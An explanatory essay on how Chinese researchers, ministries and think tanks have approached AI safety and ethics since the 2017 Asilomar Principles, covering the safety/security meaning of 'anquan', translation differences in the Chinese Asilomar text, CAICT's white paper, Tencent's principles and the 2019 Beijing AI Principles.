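# Chinese Researchers and AI Safety and Ethics, from the Asilomar Principles to Today

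## Who speaks on AI safety in China, and what do they mean by it?

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, brought more than 150 people to Asilomar in California for a conference that produced 23 principles for beneficial AI. Jeffrey Ding found in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that only one attendee, Andrew Ng, then at the search company Baidu, worked at a Chinese institution. In November 2017, researchers at the internet company Tencent and at a government think tank published a book in Chinese that discussed the principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" on AI.

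Since then, people at Chinese institutions have written AI principles, signed warnings alongside Western scientists, tested models for dangerous behaviour and drafted laws. Nearly all of them work for the state in some way, and the prominent ones hold several posts at once. Gao Wen, for example, directs Peng Cheng Lab, a government laboratory with close ties to the military. (Chinese names put the family name first, so Gao is his surname.) He is also a dean at Peking University, sits on high-level advisory bodies and has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the top leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024). Matt Sheehan follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington.

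### The institutions and who pays for them

Universities and state academies supply most of the well-known names. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a national research body whose institutes include the Institute of Automation, which works on AI, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which the scientist Zeng Yi leads. Tsinghua University, in Beijing, has Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. It also has an Institute for AI International Governance, where Xue Lan and his colleagues study policy rather than build systems. Xue chairs the expert committee that advises the science ministry on AI governance. Peking University is Tsinghua's neighbour and rival. In Shanghai, Fudan University publishes on AI governance, including a 2026 commentary on how little the big developers disclose about their models. These are all state institutions.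 *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of government-linked bodies that do safety work, cites research that the Party has a large say in university administration, hiring and research priorities.

Two laboratories do AI research on a bigger scale. The Beijing city government and the science ministry fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which trains large models and hosts what may be the country's most prestigious AI conference. Shanghai AI Laboratory, also government-backed, exists mainly to help Chinese industry and make technical breakthroughs. Although safety isn't its stated purpose, its researchers have published many safety tests.

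Ministries also have their own think tanks. The most important for AI is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT writes policy reports, has tested other people's AI systems since 2018 and manages an alliance of AI companies and universities. Companies have think tanks too. Tencent's, the Tencent Research Institute, co-wrote the 2017 book with CAICT, and Tencent has an obvious interest in how AI is regulated. Sheehan (2023) recounts in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that when officials began to worry about deepfakes, Tencent popularised a blander term, "deep synthesis", which regulators later used in the title of their rules.

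Technical standards come largely from TC260, a committee within the national standards body. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. The committee draws on the institutions above. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, as the leader of its AI safety working group, with deputies from a research institute of the police ministry, a government centre for security testing, the national computer emergency response centre and CAICT.

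Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, differs from the others. It says in its *AI Safety in China #1* that it has no funding from, or affiliation with, any government or political group. It advises on AI safety, supports researchers in China who work on it and connects them with foreign colleagues. Its founder, Brian Tse, was also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, when he appeared on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

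So "think tank" is a slightly misleading translation. In English it suggests an outside body that can tell a ministry it is wrong. CAICT is part of a ministry, and its experts help to prepare the rules that its reports discuss. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes, is a coalition of existing institutions, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it, and all of its members are under state supervision, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out. (DigiChina is a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.)

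Closeness to the state does help these people get heard. Sheehan writes that technology executives often dominate American debates on AI policy, whereas Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, and academics fill the government's advisory bodies. When he traced the origins of clauses in China's first AI regulations, he often found that they came from a scholar or a think tank. He found no sign that Xi Jinping, the Party leader, had managed the details himself.

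### The ministries

Sheehan warns against treating the Chinese bureaucracy as one actor, and AI policy illustrates why. The Ministry of Science and Technology played a large part in the 2017 national AI plan, then set up committees on ethics and governance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industry and technical standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and is the country's main online censor. The Party's first concerns about AI were news feeds and deepfakes, which involve online content, so the CAC took the lead. It drafted the rules, borrowed experts from other ministries' think tanks and then collected co-signatures. The science ministry signed neither the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms nor the 2022 one on synthetic media.

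The competition extends to standards. TC260 was already writing AI safety documents when the industry ministry set up its own AI standards committee, with a safety working group, in December 2024. The CAC has been slow to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, but it keeps its influence by working through TC260, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

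Analysts don't quite agree on which Party body the CAC is under. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Propaganda Department, while Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) places it under the Party's cyberspace commission. The practical difference is small, because Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. Either way, the agency that decides whether a chatbot may go on sale in China has controlling information as its main job.

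By 2026 the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had also become involved. That summer it and the CAC issued an AI initiative, which specialists discussed in DigiChina's *Forum* alongside a speech by Xi. Still, Asia Society finds no Chinese body that both specialises in the risks of the most advanced models and has authority across the ministries, and it finds a similar gap in Washington.

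### Safety or security?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Chinese speakers use it in their terms for national security, cybersecurity and AI safety.

In 2018 Xi said that China must ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. *Anquan* can be translated as "safe" or "secure". With "safe", the sentence is an instruction to engineers to build systems that don't malfunction or hurt people. With "secure", it sounds like defence and industrial policy, meant to stop foreign suppliers or enemies from interfering with China's technology. "Controllable" can likewise mean that an operator can switch the machine off or that the Chinese state controls the technology. Sheehan writes "safe/secure" where the context doesn't show which is meant, and he judges that Party leaders who used this phrase were for years talking about national security and sovereign control.

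In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, in a passage on public safety that also covered food, drugs, biological hazards and disaster relief. A separate section covered the control of AI-generated content. From this context, Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he couldn't tell which ones.

A single document can use *anquan* in both senses, and in others. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a CAICT white paper renders *anquan* as "security" in the title and most of the text. The white paper mentions the Asilomar Principles near the start, and its list of risks includes opaque algorithms, biased data, unemployment and threats to the political system. Among the ways AI can benefit *anquan*, it lists help with censorship and the monitoring of public opinion. Those benefits would puzzle an English reader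 expecting a paper on AI safety, but they fit official usage. State security covers politics, culture and the economy, and its first purpose is to protect the Party's hold on power, as Hellström explains in Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese political vocabulary.

When a Chinese model passes a safety test, the test may have covered political content. One Chinese standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names more than 30 risks, including biased algorithms, leaks of personal data and the wrong answers to questions about China's political system. Alex Colville of China Media Project found violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list in the standards that took effect in November 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Colville takes the standards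 as evidence that Western observers imagine an agreement on safety that doesn't exist. He is right about what the standards put first, but a regulator's checklist is weak evidence of what a computer scientist at Tsinghua means by "safety".

Some scholars draw on the overlap between safety and security. In 2025 an international relations specialist at Tongji University argued that China should classify existential risk from AI as a matter of national security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. China's leadership gives state security high priority, so this argument is a way to ask for its attention.

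The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* is similarly ambiguous. It literally means "general-purpose AI", which describes an ordinary chatbot, but it is also the Chinese term for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually implies something far more capable. A Chinese plan to develop it can therefore sound modest or enormously ambitious in English, depending on the translation.

### Ethics, safety and frontier risk

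AI ethics deals with fairness, privacy, responsibility and human dignity. It covers questions such as whether a hiring program marks women down or who pays when a driverless car hits someone. AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or the pursuit of unintended aims. Frontier AI risk, a narrower subject within safety, is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose systems. Such a system might help someone make a biological weapon, or people might lose control of it and be unable to correct or stop it.

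Chinese regulators handle ethics partly through separate rules. Since December 2023, the science ministry has required universities, institutes and companies that do high-risk research to set up ethics committees, and the industry ministry has since drawn up more detailed measures for AI, as Geopolitechs describes. In practice, ethics and safety overlap. CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, checks models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". It also checks whether a model makes "appeals for rights" or shows "anti-human inclinations", which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* treats as a possible sign of worry about loss of control.

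An institution can therefore work hard on AI safety while caring fairly little about frontier risk. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a long AI safety report from one major state-affiliated think tank accepts loss of control over AGI as a real risk but gives it medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. Many people in the West would agree with that ranking, and some of them think talk of catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes.

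"Western safety communities" is shorthand for a mixed group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by experts from many countries, reflects this mix fairly well. Its contributors come from universities such as Oxford and Berkeley, the safety lab Apollo Research, and policy organisations such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is one of its writers, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides the secretariat. The group also includes the safety teams inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The British institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models by voluntary agreement with the companies and has no power to stop a release. The clearest difference from China is that much of this community works outside government.

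### How good is the evidence?

Most people outside China who write about Chinese AI safety depend on a handful of translators: DigiChina, CSET, Jeffrey Ding and Concordia AI. Ding publishes his own translations in his newsletter, and in *ChinAI #343* he renders *anquan* as "Safety/Security" and leaves the choice to the reader. Concordia's work is hard to avoid. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025) recommends its reports under domestic policy, standards, model testing, ethics and international governance. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* used Concordia's publications as one of three English-language sources in its search for institutions. Gabriel Wagner, who helped compile the reading list, now writes Concordia's newsletter.

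Concordia also takes part in the field it reports on. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* shows that in 2026 the organization held its own safety forum at China's biggest AI gathering and published its own risk ratings of AI models. It has also written a risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its work depends on the belief that Chinese and Western experts can cooperate. None of this makes its reporting false, and much of it concerns published documents that a reader of Chinese can check. Its choice of what to report is harder to check, because a newsletter about extreme risks will naturally focus on the paragraph about loss of control in a document that is mostly about something else.

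The evidence also has gaps. Wagner and colleagues warn that official English versions of government documents sometimes differ from the Chinese in important ways. As of June 2025, they knew of no systematic study of how much money goes into AI safety in China. By the end of that year, the standards-setting body had also become less open about its work, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025).

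The other difficulty is that few Chinese experts will contradict Xi's stated wishes, and the list of politically sensitive subjects has grown under him. AI regulation has so far been one of the freer areas. In 2023 Sheehan found the debate unusually lively, perhaps because the questions are technical and new and no ministry had yet committed to a position. Even so, when a Chinese scientist is silent on surveillance or censorship, an outsider cannot infer what that scientist thinks.

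What people do say is better evidence, though it can't be taken entirely at face value. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay that collects such statements, says some experts may speak up mainly to join a global class of farsighted technologists, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. It considers it quite unlikely that the statements are a show for foreigners. The date of a statement also matters, because a scientist who warned about loss of control before the Party took up AI safety had less to gain by it than one who does so now.

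## How were the Asilomar Principles read in China?

The conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017. It was a sequel to a meeting the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in 2015, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER 2017), a Cambridge institute that works on threats to humanity's survival. CSER's three founders all gave talks or sat on panels, and sister institutes at Cambridge and Oxford also sent people.

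Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University who attended the Asilomar conference, thought the job was hard because the field had "no cohesive identity" (Stanford CIS, *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*). *Remember the Asilomar Principles?*, a blog post by The Servitor, reports that each principle in the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants. That threshold favours wording that almost nobody objects to, and many of the 23 principles are loose enough for people with very different politics to sign.

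### What the principles ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are divided into three groups. The first group, on research issues, has five principles covering the aims, funding and culture of AI research. The fifth, on avoiding races, is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that nobody skimps on safety standards.

The next 13, on ethics and values, are closer to ordinary politics:

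- Clause 10, on value alignment, asks designers of highly autonomous systems to make sure that the systems' goals and behaviour match human values for as long as they run.
- Clause 13 says that the use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably curtail" people's liberty. A lot depends on who decides what is unreasonable.
- Clause 15 wants the prosperity that AI creates to benefit all of humanity.
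- Clause 16 leaves it to humans to choose whether to hand a decision to an AI system at all, and how.
- Clause 18 opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person choosing the target. It doesn't oppose the weapons themselves.

The last five principles concern longer-term issues. Clause 21 calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people counts as much as the certain death of a million, so a low probability alone doesn't make a catastrophe a low priority. Clause 22 requires strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could quickly lead to runaway growth. Under Clause 23, developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI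 that far exceeds human abilities, only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

The institute's page gives two totals for the signatures. A counter at the top shows 5,720, but a sentence further down lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, or 3,542 in all. The counter is probably more up to date, because it matches the total in the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, which lists 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others.

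The principles gained support in the United States. Research leaders at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed them, and California's legislature unanimously backed them in August 2018 (Future of Life Institute, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles*, 2018).

### Counting the Chinese participants

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding notes that Andrew Ng was the only participant from a Chinese institution and makes two similar points about the institute's other work, crediting the points to Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The institute's AI safety programme had funded 37 researchers and 45 publications, but none of that research took place at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed the institute's open letter for a ban on autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong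 Kong. By that count, none of these researchers worked at a mainland Chinese institution.

According to Ding's table, 13.1% of the world's AI experts were in China. If they had signed the letter in proportion to their numbers, about 450 signatories would have come from Chinese institutions.

The counts are harder to interpret as a measure of concern for safety. The Future of Life Institute, in a short note also titled *Asilomar AI Principles*, calls its conferences invite-only. The attendance figure therefore depends on whom the organisers knew and chose, and it leaves out Chinese scientists who worked abroad. To win a grant, a researcher also has to hear of the programme, write a convincing proposal in English and have an employer that will accept money from an American charity. Ding doesn't give the number of Chinese applicants, so the zero could mean that nobody applied or that every applicant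 was rejected.

The weapons letter is an awkward test of interest in AI safety, though it looks like better evidence because signing was free and took a minute. Ding notes elsewhere in the report that Li Deyi, the head of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence at the time, was also a major general in the People's Liberation Army. A professor at a Chinese state university who was worried about runaway AI might still have had good reasons not to sign a public demand about what armies may buy.

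All three counts measure contact with one American nonprofit, and they show hardly any. Ding concludes, slightly more broadly, that China had little engagement with Western institutions on AI safety. But in the same report he lists as a myth the belief that China had little or no discussion of AI ethics and safety.

### The 2017 State Council plan

On 20 July 2017, six months after Asilomar, China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation AI Development Plan. Officials had begun to rethink their AI strategy after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in March 2016. Two professors who consulted on the plan called the match a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

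The plan is largely about industry. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the core AI industry is to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan sets goals for regulation on the same timetable. By 2020 China would have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas. By 2025 it would have an initial set of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms, and be able to assess and control the security of AI. By 2030 the laws and norms would be "more comprehensive". Unlike the industry targets, the "initial establishment" of laws has no clear test of completion.

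The State Council's plan gave a few further specifics, though Ding complained that it gave none. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by MERICS, a research institute in Berlin that studies China, points out that the plan also calls for research on legal and ethical problems, an ethical framework for people and machines that work together, and codes of conduct for those who design AI products. Ding himself later drew attention to passages in the plan about alienation between humans and robots. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he suggested that, depending on how one reads them, they might anticipate the problem of AI whose goals differ from people's.

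The State Council wanted AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", though *anquan*, the word translated as "safe", can also mean "secure". It also expected AI to help the authorities follow changes in what groups of people think and feel, and to play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. That ambition fits poorly with clause 13, since it would be hard to monitor a population's state of mind without curtailing at least its perceived liberty.

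Whether China kept the 2017 plan's promise for 2025 depends on how strictly one reads it. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still found a mixture of fragmented laws, technical standards and rules for single sectors, such as self-driving cars and finance. The plan doesn't promise one overarching AI law, so a generous reader could call the promise kept, although Chinese scholars have since drafted such laws. Policy has swung between growth and control since 2017, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), as the leadership's view of China's technological and economic strength has changed.

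### The book by Tencent and CAICT

The book that discussed the Asilomar Principles came out in Chinese four months after the plan. GovAI's *China AI Syllabus* lists it as *Artificial Intelligence: A National Strategic Initiative*, published by Renmin University Press. Its four institutional authors were Tencent's research institute, Tencent's AI laboratory, Tencent's platform for outside developers, and CAICT's Internet Law Research Center. The center advises government departments on legislation, according to the publisher's description of the English edition, Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

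The opening chapter of *Artificial Intelligence* discusses fear of AI and reports an online survey from May and June 2017. Tencent's researchers received 2,968 replies, two thirds of them from men and more than half from people with some professional connection to AI. They acknowledged that such a sample can't represent China as a whole. When asked what "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, more than half of respondents mentioned AlphaGo and robots, and "terminator" was another common answer. Among those who considered themselves very knowledgeable about AI, 83% expected it to be good for society, compared with 59% of those who said they understood little. The researchers suggested that a lack of understanding may lead to "ignorant fear", but another explanation is that people who work on a technology, or like it, both learn more about it and think better of it.

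The chapter on the principles takes the fear more seriously. The abstract of Tencent Research Institute's *23 "Strong Regulations" for AI* (2021) begins with Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that humans should feel humbled even if they could keep machines subservient by switching off the power. It then cites leading academics' concern that machines more intelligent than people might threaten humankind. It doesn't mention privacy or unemployment, the usual subjects of AI ethics. The stated aim is beneficial, safe, reliable and controllable AI that doesn't endanger human survival. This wording combines the State Council's formula, "safe, reliable and controllable", with "beneficial", a word the Future of Life Institute often uses.

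Both phrases Ding quoted from the chapter are more colourful in Chinese. "Strong regulations" is *jungui* (军规), literally "military regulations", which Chinese readers also know from the title of Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. According to the translator's note, the phrase simply suggests strict rules, and the chapter isn't about armies. "Controlling spells" is *jinguzhou* (紧箍咒), the "band-tightening spell" from the classic novel *Journey to the West*. The Monkey King, a rebel with enormous powers, wears a metal band around his head. When he disobeys the monk he is escorting, the monk recites the spell and the band tightens until the pain stops him. The monk could never beat him in a fight, so the spell is a rather good image for controlling something stronger than its master.

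Ding wrote that the chapter "calls for" these strong regulations and spells, but according to the abstract, governments and companies "are beginning to explore" them. The title refers to 23 strong regulations, and there are 23 Asilomar Principles, so the phrase is probably the book's name for the principles. If so, the chapter recommended a list that nobody can enforce, and English readers who took "strong regulations" as a demand for tough new laws were mistaken.

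Other chapters fit this reading. Tencent Research Institute's *AI Governance* (2021) argues that policy makers need good evidence and should keep pace with the industry's development, and that officials who apply old rules indiscriminately are likely to "kill technological innovation". This position suited Tencent, but many people with no stake in the company would agree with it. The institute's *Ten Trends in Artificial Intelligence Law* (2021) treats the State Council's plan as a signal to lawyers. It welcomes the call for AI laws and ethical norms, and gives equal attention to "smart courts" that use AI to collect evidence and analyse cases, and to new university courses that combine AI with law.

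The book also argues that China should help to construct ethical guidelines for AI and "go from being a follower to being a leader" in legislation, education and the response to problems that AI causes. Ding reads this as a bid for the strategic high ground. It could also be sincere, since a country that wants to lead on ethics has to do some work on it. China was already making headway in technical standards. A Huawei executive, Wael Diab, chaired a new AI committee of the two main international standards bodies, and the committee scheduled its first meeting for Beijing in April 2018. A source familiar with the discussions told Ding that other countries had contested both decisions.

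CAICT launched the book with a seminar on law and governance in November 2017. The guests included representatives of the Supreme People's Court and Tencent's chief research officer, Si Xiao. Shen Weixing, dean of the law school at Tsinghua University, argued that AI's development was an unalterable trend, which society should embrace rather than worry about too much. Li Guobin, president of the Beijing Research Institute for Communication Law, wanted scholars to tackle the legal and policy problems before they arose. Ding worked from a published summary of the event, so the record of each man's view is only about a sentence long. On that evidence, they disagreed about how early to act, and neither suggested that China should slow AI down.

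A Western reader in 2018 could easily have given this one book too much weight. Ding told McKinsey in an interview that he began by translating chapters of it and emailing them to colleagues, and that the emails grew into his newsletter, ChinAI. Much early English-language knowledge of Chinese AI ethics therefore goes back to a text by one company and one ministry's think tank. Other people in China were discussing the subject too. Shanghai Academy's *A Lively Discussion on Industrial Codes and Ethical Standards of AI* (2017), for example, reported on a salon held in Shanghai on 30 November 2017, although one invited speaker, Sun Mingjun, worked at CAICT, the same think tank.

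### The principles in Chinese

The Future of Life Institute's page links to versions of the *Asilomar AI Principles* in Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian. The downloads for one Shanghai Jiao Tong University course include a bilingual copy, with each clause in English and then in Chinese. This handout shows what a student who relied on the Chinese would have learned, but not how widely Chinese universities taught the principles.

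The Chinese translation conveys most clauses well, but changes the meaning of some. Clause 21 refers plainly to risks that concern human survival, and clause 13 still protects people's freedom, real or perceived. Clause 1 opposes "undirected intelligence" in English but intelligence that humans don't control in Chinese, which turns a remark about the purpose of research into one about loss of control. The heading of clause 10, "Value Alignment", becomes something like "value belonging", although the sentence below it is accurate. In clause 11, the "rights" that AI should respect become "power", probably through a typing error, since both Chinese words are pronounced *quanli*.

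The Chinese version of clause 19 almost reverses its meaning. The English warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus on them, so readers learn not to be sure that AI will stall. The Chinese warns against assumptions that are too high, which readers would take as advice not to expect too much of AI, and adds that people haven't yet agreed on this point.

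The change in clause 17 matters more politically. In the English, the power that people gain by controlling highly advanced AI should respect and improve the "social and civic processes" on which a healthy society depends. In the Chinese, the power belongs to the AI, and "processes" has become "order". This turns a warning to whoever controls the AI, which might include a government, into a warning about the AI itself. The change is more likely the work of a hurried translator struggling with a clumsy English sentence than of a censor, who would probably have changed clause 13 too.

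Ding also found a wide range of Chinese AI researchers involved in translating a longer Western text, *Ethically Aligned Design*. It was the main report of a global initiative on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems that the IEEE, an international association of engineers, had started. The translation work qualifies his counts, because it shows Chinese researchers taking part in a Western ethics project when almost none had dealings with the Future of Life Institute.

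### What CAICT borrowed

The *AI Security White Paper* from CAICT, an institution close to the government, was translated by DigiChina in February 2019. Early on, it mentions the 23 principles, together with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, as a recent stage in a history that begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Much later, it recommends that the government guide universities, companies and institutes in setting up centres for research on AI ethics and in writing norms for the people who design AI. Parts of the next sentence seem to resemble the Asilomar Principles.

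| Asilomar clause | Asilomar wording | CAICT's wording, in DigiChina's translation |
|---|---|---|
| 10, value alignment | Systems' "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values" | "improve the consistency of AI with human values" |
| 15, shared prosperity | "economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly" | "the entire society can share in the economic prosperity created by AI" |
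| 18, arms race | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" | "avoid an AI arms race between countries" |

CAICT doesn't credit the principles at this point, but it named the source earlier in the document. One sentence contains three matching ideas, one of them with the same phrase, "economic prosperity created by AI", which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The word "consistency" also fits, because the Chinese version of clause 10 asks for goals that are "consistent with" human values, and translating that back into English would give something close to CAICT's phrase.

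CAICT's version differs from the Asilomar Principles in small ways. Under clause 15, the prosperity AI creates should benefit "all of humanity", but in CAICT's version it should benefit "the entire society", which most naturally means Chinese society. Clause 10 covers highly autonomous systems throughout their operation, while CAICT's version applies loosely to AI in general. CAICT also extends the clause on avoiding an arms race from lethal autonomous weapons to AI as a whole. This fits awkwardly with the rest of its advice, which is to seize the initiative in international competition and to treat faster innovation as the main task, with law and ethics as a safeguard.

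CAICT surrounded this sentence with material that has no counterpart in the Asilomar Principles, including passages on threats to the political system and on monitoring public opinion, which it justifies on national security grounds. It also urges AI companies to work with public security firms on surveillance and managing public opinion.

The white paper does call for privacy protection. It recommends a law on personal information that borrows from the European Union's data protection regulation, protects users' right to know and prevents excessive use of their data. That passage places duties on those who process data, and a later one singles out the large internet platforms. Ding described the same pattern in the 2019 podcast, saying that privacy in Chinese discussions tends to mean that companies don't leak or misuse people's data, and less often that individuals have protection from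 government surveillance. A Chinese official who understands privacy this way can support both clause 13 and public-opinion monitoring. Ding also warned against exaggerating the contrast with the United States, given how much American companies and security agencies intrude on privacy.

Ding also doubted that such ideas should be treated as Western exports. A white paper on AI standards, which Chinese government bodies and companies issued in 2018, says that the design goals of AI should agree with the interests and morals of most humans. Ding commented that people everywhere want systems to be controllable and reliable. He is surely right that the general idea didn't have to come from Asilomar, but it is hard to deny that the wording of CAICT's sentence draws on the principles.

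That sentence takes nothing from Asilomar's longer-term principles. In May 2019, however, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, whose drafting Zeng Yi led, called for continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

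## What principles did Chinese institutions write for themselves?

The best-known Chinese principles on AI date from 2018 to 2021. A company wrote the first set, a government committee wrote the last, and none of the sets includes penalties for violations.

### Tencent's four words

Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman and chief executive, proposed in 2018 that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Si Xiao (Jason Si in English), the head of the company's think tank, the Tencent Research Institute, shortened the four words to "ARCC", pronounced "ark". He wrote that Noah's Ark preserved human civilization and that AI needs its own "ethical ark".

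Si used "Available" to cover both wide access to AI and respect for human dignity, rights and freedoms. In May 2019 the World Economic Forum (2019) published an article that suggested Ma's framework as a possible foundation for governing AI in China and beyond, and credited the Asilomar Principles as an early effort of the same kind.

Tencent's earlier principles were a promise about its own conduct, with nobody outside the company to check it. MERICS still considered them the most detailed set from any Chinese company in 2021. The principles Tencent now publishes are mostly about managing risk and no longer include wide access. The company promises to tell users what its AI can't do and to set "safety red lines", though it doesn't name any there.

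### Zeng Yi's comparison of 27 documents

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, collected 27 sets of AI principles from around the world: 13 from academia and nonprofits, four from governments and ten from companies. The Asilomar Principles come first on the list. The only Chinese set is the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which Zeng had led the work on. A research centre of the science ministry provided the funding.

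The three researchers chose ten topics, such as privacy, accountability, and AGI and superintelligence, and picked keywords for each by hand. They then expanded the lists with word2vec, a program that represents each word as a row of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. For each keyword, the program ranked other words by similarity, and the researchers kept only those ranked above the first word that clearly didn't belong. For "fairness", this added "fair", "fairer" and "unfair".

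A document counted as covering a topic if it contained at least one word from that topic's list, and its score was the share of the ten topics it covered. The Harmonious Principles covered eight and tied for seventh place. They ranked only 16th when the researchers counted keywords, because they touched on most topics without going into detail.

One document covered all ten topics, but most didn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Companies wrote a lot about collaboration and less about security and privacy, which the researchers suggest may be because those subjects are sensitive for them. Governments wrote more about security, but significantly less about accountability than academics did. That last result is weak because the government group has only four documents, two of them from the same Japanese ministry.

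The method also gives a document that dismisses superintelligence in half a sentence the same score as one with a plan for it, and more data would not fix this weakness. Zeng and his colleagues were aware of related problems, noting that "race" means competition in the Asilomar Principles and ethnicity in a trade union's list.

They ended by recommending that academia and industry take safety more seriously, that people writing AI principles plan for AGI and superintelligence, and that "human-centered" design be replaced by "harmonious" design, which treats future AI as a living system alongside people. Few Western principles of the time went as far as the last recommendation.

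The database has since grown to more than 100 documents. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, finds "deep ethical convergence" across cultures in these documents. However, Younas took the shared themes from the project's own list of keywords, which made finding agreement more likely. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warned against celebrating this sort of consensus, because high-level principles can hide deep political disagreement. Fairness and privacy appear on nearly everyone's list, but their inclusion is weak evidence of how a government will use a camera network.

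### Three documents in 24 days

On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles, with Zeng as lead drafter. Seven of the 15 principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. Tsinghua, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed them the same day. The alliance's members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

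The drafters included a clause on AGI and superintelligence. They also urged caution about uses of AI that could greatly affect employment, and wanted people to be able to withdraw their data when something unexpected happens. They wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology without hindering its proper use.

TechNode's *Beijing AI principles* (2019) called the document the first public-sector declaration of AI principles from China. The science ministry, which backs the academy, had very likely approved the text, though the State Council had neither written nor endorsed it. TechNode also found the document, like principles elsewhere, too vague about real uses of AI. Zeng's team had partly acknowledged this by calling for more specific guidelines for particular fields in one of the 15 principles.

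Six days later, on 31 May, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline. A group led by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had founded the alliance in 2017. By 2019 it had more than 250 ordinary members, and its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to DigiChina. The draft was open for comment until the end of June, so nobody had signed it at that stage, and DigiChina couldn't tell whether every member would.

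The pledge is more concrete than the Beijing Principles in places. Article 5 commits members to build systems that humans can supervise and promptly take over, to avoid the harm from "loss of system control". In 2019 the drafters were more likely thinking of driverless cars than superintelligence, but the rule would be useful for both. Members would also keep testing their algorithms to prevent discrimination by race, nationality or religious belief, among other things (Article 9), and carry out ethical reviews (Article 10).

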